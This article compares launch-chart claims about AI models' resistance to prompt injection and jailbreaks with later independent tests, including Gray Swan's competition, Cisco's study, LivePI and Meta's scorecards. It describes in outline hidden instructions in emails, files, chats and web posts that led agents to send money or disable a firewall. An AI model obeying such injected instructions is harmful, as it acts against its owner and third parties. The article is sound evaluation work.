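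GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves, so it faced fewer scenarios and fewer attempts than Opus 4.5. In a follow-up experiment that gives a fairer comparison, Gray Swan ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.1 worked against Opus 4.5 at most 5% of the time. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time against every other model, including GPT-5.1.

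Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, but Gray Swan included it in the follow-up. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. The design slightly favoured Gemini, because contestants hadn't aimed any of the attacks at it, while 44 had already succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least half of those 44 worked again, which accounts for about a third of Opus 4.5's 67 or so failures.

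The competition therefore confirms the launch chart's ordering of both headline pairs for indirect injection. Opus 4.5 led with reasoning on in the chart and off in the competition, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on that setting. However, the competition is only partly independent of the chart, because Gray Swan was behind both and Anthropic had proposed the competition.

### Opus 4.5 in Cisco's study

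Cisco had no part in the launch chart. Conley and Chang tested attacks by the user, which the chart almost certainly pooled with hidden instructions. Their study included Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.1. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for some of the 15 models. The single-prompt rates for the two Amazon models are calculated from the published differences.

| Model | Single prompt | Several messages |
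|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |

Opus 4.5 did far better than Gemini 3 Pro in both halves of the study, so that pair is confirmed for jailbreaks too.

Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-prompt attack success rate of all 15 models, but its lead over GPT-5.4 is small enough to be due to chance. Out of 2,006 prompts, about 44 succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 55 against GPT-5.4.

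When attackers could use several messages, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 points below Opus 4.5. With about 466 attacks on each model, the margin of error would be about 3.8 points if the attacks were independent. It is probably larger, because the attacks on each model came from about 97 conversations and so weren't independent. The two models are best treated as tied. Nova 2 Lite wasn't in Anthropic's chart, so this result can't contradict the chart's ordering of any two models, but it counts against reading Anthropic's claim about "any other frontier model" as a claim about jailbreaks.

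A model can fail on a third of single prompts and still come first against a persistent attacker, perhaps partly because the two halves of the test covered different subjects. Profanity and specialised advice were among the weakest areas for single prompts, while murder and human exploitation were among the weakest over several messages. A model trained to be strict about violence but lenient about profanity would do much better in the second half, regardless of the number of messages.

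The four extra pairs mostly agree with the chart. Attacks over several messages succeeded 12.97% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 13.53% against Haiku 4.5, far below Gemini 3 Pro's rate. Single-prompt attacks succeeded no more than 3.64% of the time against either model. The evidence for their pairs with GPT-5.1 is weaker. Dziemian and colleagues describe the Claude family as the most robust overall in the follow-up experiment, ahead of Grok 4 and the GPT models, but a ranking of families doesn't show which of two particular models is more robust. The chart's order is therefore confirmed for four of the six pairs and probably right for the other two.

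### What LivePI adds

University researchers have tested some of the next generation of models in more realistic conditions. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act as a personal agent, on a real virtual machine. They gave it working test accounts for email and chat, a folder of files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, and hid malicious instructions in the material the agent would read. An attack counted only if it influenced the agent and achieved its goal, such as sending money or switching off the firewall.

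The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for three of the five models. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Where the attack was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Emails | 50 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Local files | 50 | 0 | 34 | 30 |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Public web posts | 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
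| All cases | 169 | 10.7 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| All except group chats | 154 | 1.9 | 20.1 | 22.7 |

The tie in group chats probably has more to do with OpenClaw than with the models. Zhao and colleagues inspected the program and found that it passed messages from anyone in a group to the model with the label "user", which it also used for its owner but not for text from tools. A model that follows its user's instructions will therefore follow a stranger's too. A chart with only the group-chat row would make the three models look equally safe. Without that row, Gemini's rate is nearly 12 times Opus 4.6's, compared with 2.8 times when the row is included.

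Overall, 46 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex and 50 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is too close to rank them. Their order also depends on where the attacks were placed. Gemini did better with emails and slightly better with files, but it was the only one of the three models to follow the attackers' instructions in web posts. A benchmark with more web posts would put GPT-5.3-Codex clearly ahead, and one with more emails would favour Gemini.

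In this small study, Zhao and colleagues ran each case once and published no confidence intervals. They used GPT-5.3 as the judge and supplemented its judgments with checks of what the agent had actually done. GPT-5.3 belongs to the same family as GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the models tested. Any bias towards its own family should have helped GPT-5.3-Codex, which still did much worse than Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in both LivePI and Meta's April scorecard, so LivePI supports Meta's order for these two rivals. This pair doesn't add to the count, because neither model was the new one in Meta's chart. The LivePI results also can't be used to check GPT-5.4's position, because LivePI included GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a different model.

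### A competitor's figures

The April scorecard includes results from ART, Gray Swan's older collection of recorded attacks. According to Meta, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 4.6, 1.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.2% against GPT-5.4 and 6.7% against Meta's own Muse Spark. These models are newer than those in the Opus 4.5 chart, so the results can't confirm how that chart ordered any pair of models. But they show Claude ahead of OpenAI's and Google's models again one generation later, and they come from a competitor with reason to prefer a different result.

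The order of GPT-5.4 and Gemini is much less certain. Gemini was 0.2 points better with one attempt but worse with a hundred. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 did better with one attempt (2.0% against 3.0%). A later test that ranked either model above the other would therefore match at least one result in Meta's report.

### How Muse Spark went from last to best of the rest

Muse Spark ranked last of four models on ART in April. In Anthropic's July comparison for Opus 5, the model labelled "Muse Spark" was the most robust of those not made by Anthropic. The version of Muse Spark, the benchmark and the rivals could all have changed between the two comparisons, which may explain the apparent reversal. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

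| Published | Test | Muse Spark | Other models | Muse Spark's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, by Meta | ART, 1 attempt | 6.7 (original version) | Opus 4.6: 0.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.0; GPT-5.4: 1.2 | Last of 4 |
| July, by Meta | ART, 1 attempt | 6.1 (original version) | Opus 4.8: 0.1; GPT-5.5: 0.8; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.0 | Last of 4 |
| July, by Meta | ART, 1 attempt | 0.3 (version 1.1) | Opus 4.8: 0.1; GPT-5.5: 0.8; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.0 | Second of 4 |
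| July, by Anthropic | Newer benchmark, 15 attempts | 16.5 (version not stated) | Opus 4.8: 5.5; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0; GPT-5.5: 20.8 | Best non-Claude model |

The change in rivals doesn't explain Muse Spark's rise. GPT-5.5 had a slightly lower rate on ART than GPT-5.4, which made OpenAI's model a little harder to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only rival in both the April and July comparisons, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's July result isn't comparable with the others, so the July results can't be used to retest any pair from April.

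The change of version explains the rise, which appears even on the same benchmark. Meta's July report gives ART results for both versions. The original is still last, while version 1.1 is second only to Opus 4.8. The improvement also holds with more attempts. The rate fell from 31.8% to 3.2% with ten attempts, and from 66.6% to 23.8% with a hundred, compared with 30.8% for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic almost certainly tested version 1.1 of Muse Spark, because it used rivals' public services and outside developers had been able to use the original only in a private preview. The results also fit, because Anthropic's comparison puts Opus 4.8, Muse Spark and GPT-5.5 in the same order as Meta's ART results for version 1.1.

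The benchmark changed too, and its effect is harder to isolate. With ten attempts, the original Muse Spark's rate on ART was about five times GPT-5.5's. If Anthropic had tested that version, the new attacks would have had to reverse this gap and put Muse Spark slightly ahead. A different set of attacks could favour a different model, but that is a much less likely explanation than the upgrade Meta had already documented.

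Safeguards could also have helped, because the public service may have had some that Gray Swan's ART test lacked. But the safeguards Meta describes for version 1.1 mainly target misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking. Meta advises customers to add their own controls and discusses system-level defences against prompt injection for a possible future launch.

The best explanation for the apparent reversal is therefore a new model with nearly the same name. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by adding "1.1" to the label.

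### The count

The table covers four prompt injection charts with named rivals. It leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could test, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro result that Anthropic says is not comparable.

| Launch chart | Rival | Order at launch | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.5 better | Gray Swan's competition and follow-up | Confirmed |
| Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Opus 4.5 better | Gray Swan's follow-up; Cisco, for jailbreaks | Confirmed |
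| Muse Spark | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark worse than all three | None counted | 3 untested |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Muse Spark 1.1 better | Anthropic's July comparison | Tied |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 worse | Anthropic's July comparison | Tied |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark 1.1 better | Not comparable | Untested |
| Opus 5 | Muse Spark, GPT-5.5, three GPT-5.6 models | Opus 5 better than all five | None counted | 5 untested |

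Of the 13 pairs, two are confirmed, two are tied, none is reversed and nine are untested.

In both ties, the models rank in the same order as on Meta's chart, and they are marked as ties only because Anthropic's comparison used 28 scenarios. Muse Spark led GPT-5.5 by 4.3 points, or a little more than one scenario. Muse Spark trailed Opus 4.8 by 11 points, or about three scenarios, but the margin of error, calculated the same way as for Opus 5's leads, is about 16 points. Both results depend on Anthropic having tested version 1.1.

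Two confirmations are too few to show that reversals are rare. If later tests reversed half of all launch pairs, there would still be a one-in-four chance of seeing no reversals in two independent pairs. Even if the ties count as agreement, finding no reversals in four pairs is compatible with a true reversal rate of about 50%. The uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest because both confirmed pairs involve Opus 4.5 and rely partly on the firm that supplied the original test.

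The sample is probably also biased towards agreement, because Opus 4.5 had a large lead in its launch chart and large leads are harder to reverse than small ones. A better sample would include many pairs of models that were only a few points apart at launch, which are also the pairs for which buyers most need independent tests.

The count is hard to extend because a developer may replace a model before an outside team has finished testing it. Researchers could keep a few superseded models in each new study to check old launch claims. The UK and US government institutes could also produce a separate ranking from the competition data Gray Swan gave them.

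### How often a different test changes the order

Some reversals are likely even if every tester is careful, because no two tests are identical. In Cisco's study, Gemini 3 Pro beat Nova Lite by about 45 points on single-prompt attacks and lost by about 44 on attacks spread over several messages. If a developer had put one result on a launch chart and an outsider had published the other, the second would have seemed to refute the first, even though they measure different kinds of attack. Gemini 3 Pro's fall on hallucination charts similarly came from a change of formula.

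Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model in November, has enough data for a rough estimate of how often this happens. It includes several safety tests of Beam and named open-weight rivals, and some of the tests differ in only one or two respects.

Reflection AI used a fixed test and an adaptive test to measure how agents respond to harmful requests. In the fixed test, each model continued from the same dangerous point in a task already under way. In the adaptive test, another model played a malicious user who began with a legitimate request and then pressed for something harmful over as many as 15 turns. The table shows how often some of the models complied, in per cent.

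| Model | Fixed test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3 | 13.7 |
| Beam | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Muse Glimmer | 2.1 | 18.6 |
| Inkling 1T | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 7.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | 47.0 |

Across all 13 models, 47 pairs from different developers had different scores on the fixed test. The adaptive test reversed the order of 12 of them, or about a quarter. That fraction probably overstates the problem a little, since five of the 12 pairs were only 0.3 points apart on the fixed test and would count as ties under a stricter rule. Beam tied for first place on the fixed test and came sixth on the adaptive one.

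Fewer pairs reversed when the tests differed less. Reflection AI also ran 11 models on two indirect injection benchmarks that used the same agent software and fixed attack message, and differed only in their tasks and tools. Of the 50 pairs of models from different developers that were not tied on either benchmark, four reversed order.

In three of those four, at least one of the two gaps was small enough to ignore. The fourth looks like a true reversal. Attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer 3.0% of the time on the first benchmark and 17.0% on the second, while the rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash were 17.9% and 10.0%. Both gaps are large, and the model versions, the attack and the measure were the same each time. Both orders are valid because each model is safer in some kinds of work than in others, so it would be too broad to claim that either one is better at resisting prompt injection in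 general.

These figures come from one company's tests of open-weight models, and they compare tests within a single document, not a launch chart with a later study. They still suggest that a reversal is weak evidence against a chart when the later test used a different type of attacker, because such reversals are fairly common. Reversals are rarer when the later test used the same attacks and settings on similar tasks, so those deserve an explanation.

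### Tests that can't separate the models

A tie can also be misleading, because some tests are too easy or too hard to show a difference between models. In LivePI's group chats, every attack worked. In one of Meta's two coding tests for Muse Spark 1.1, short exercises contained instructions to steal a password-like key. Attackers never succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1 or Opus 4.8, even with five attempts, and single attempts against GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.8% of the time.

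Meta's second coding test used longer tasks from real software projects. Single attempts succeeded 1.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 24.2% against Muse Spark 1.1 and 51.5% against GPT-5.5. The three models had looked about equally robust in the first test.

A weak attacker can hide differences in the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that every model tested became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable. It also reports very low success rates for Siren, an open-source attacker, even against an older generation of models. Meta used Siren for its AgentDojo results in July, where single attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2% against GPT-5.5. A stronger attacker might well separate the three. Siren can still be useful, since it succeeded 11.9% of the time against the original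 Muse Spark.

An attacker's earlier training can also distort an ordering. When Gray Swan tested Beam with Shade, Reflection AI warned that comparisons between models needed caution because the injection attacker had trained against Claude models. If a later Shade test ranked a Claude model below a rival, the result might reflect that training rather than a real weakness. A Claude lead in the same test would be more convincing than an equal lead against an attacker that had not trained on Claude models.
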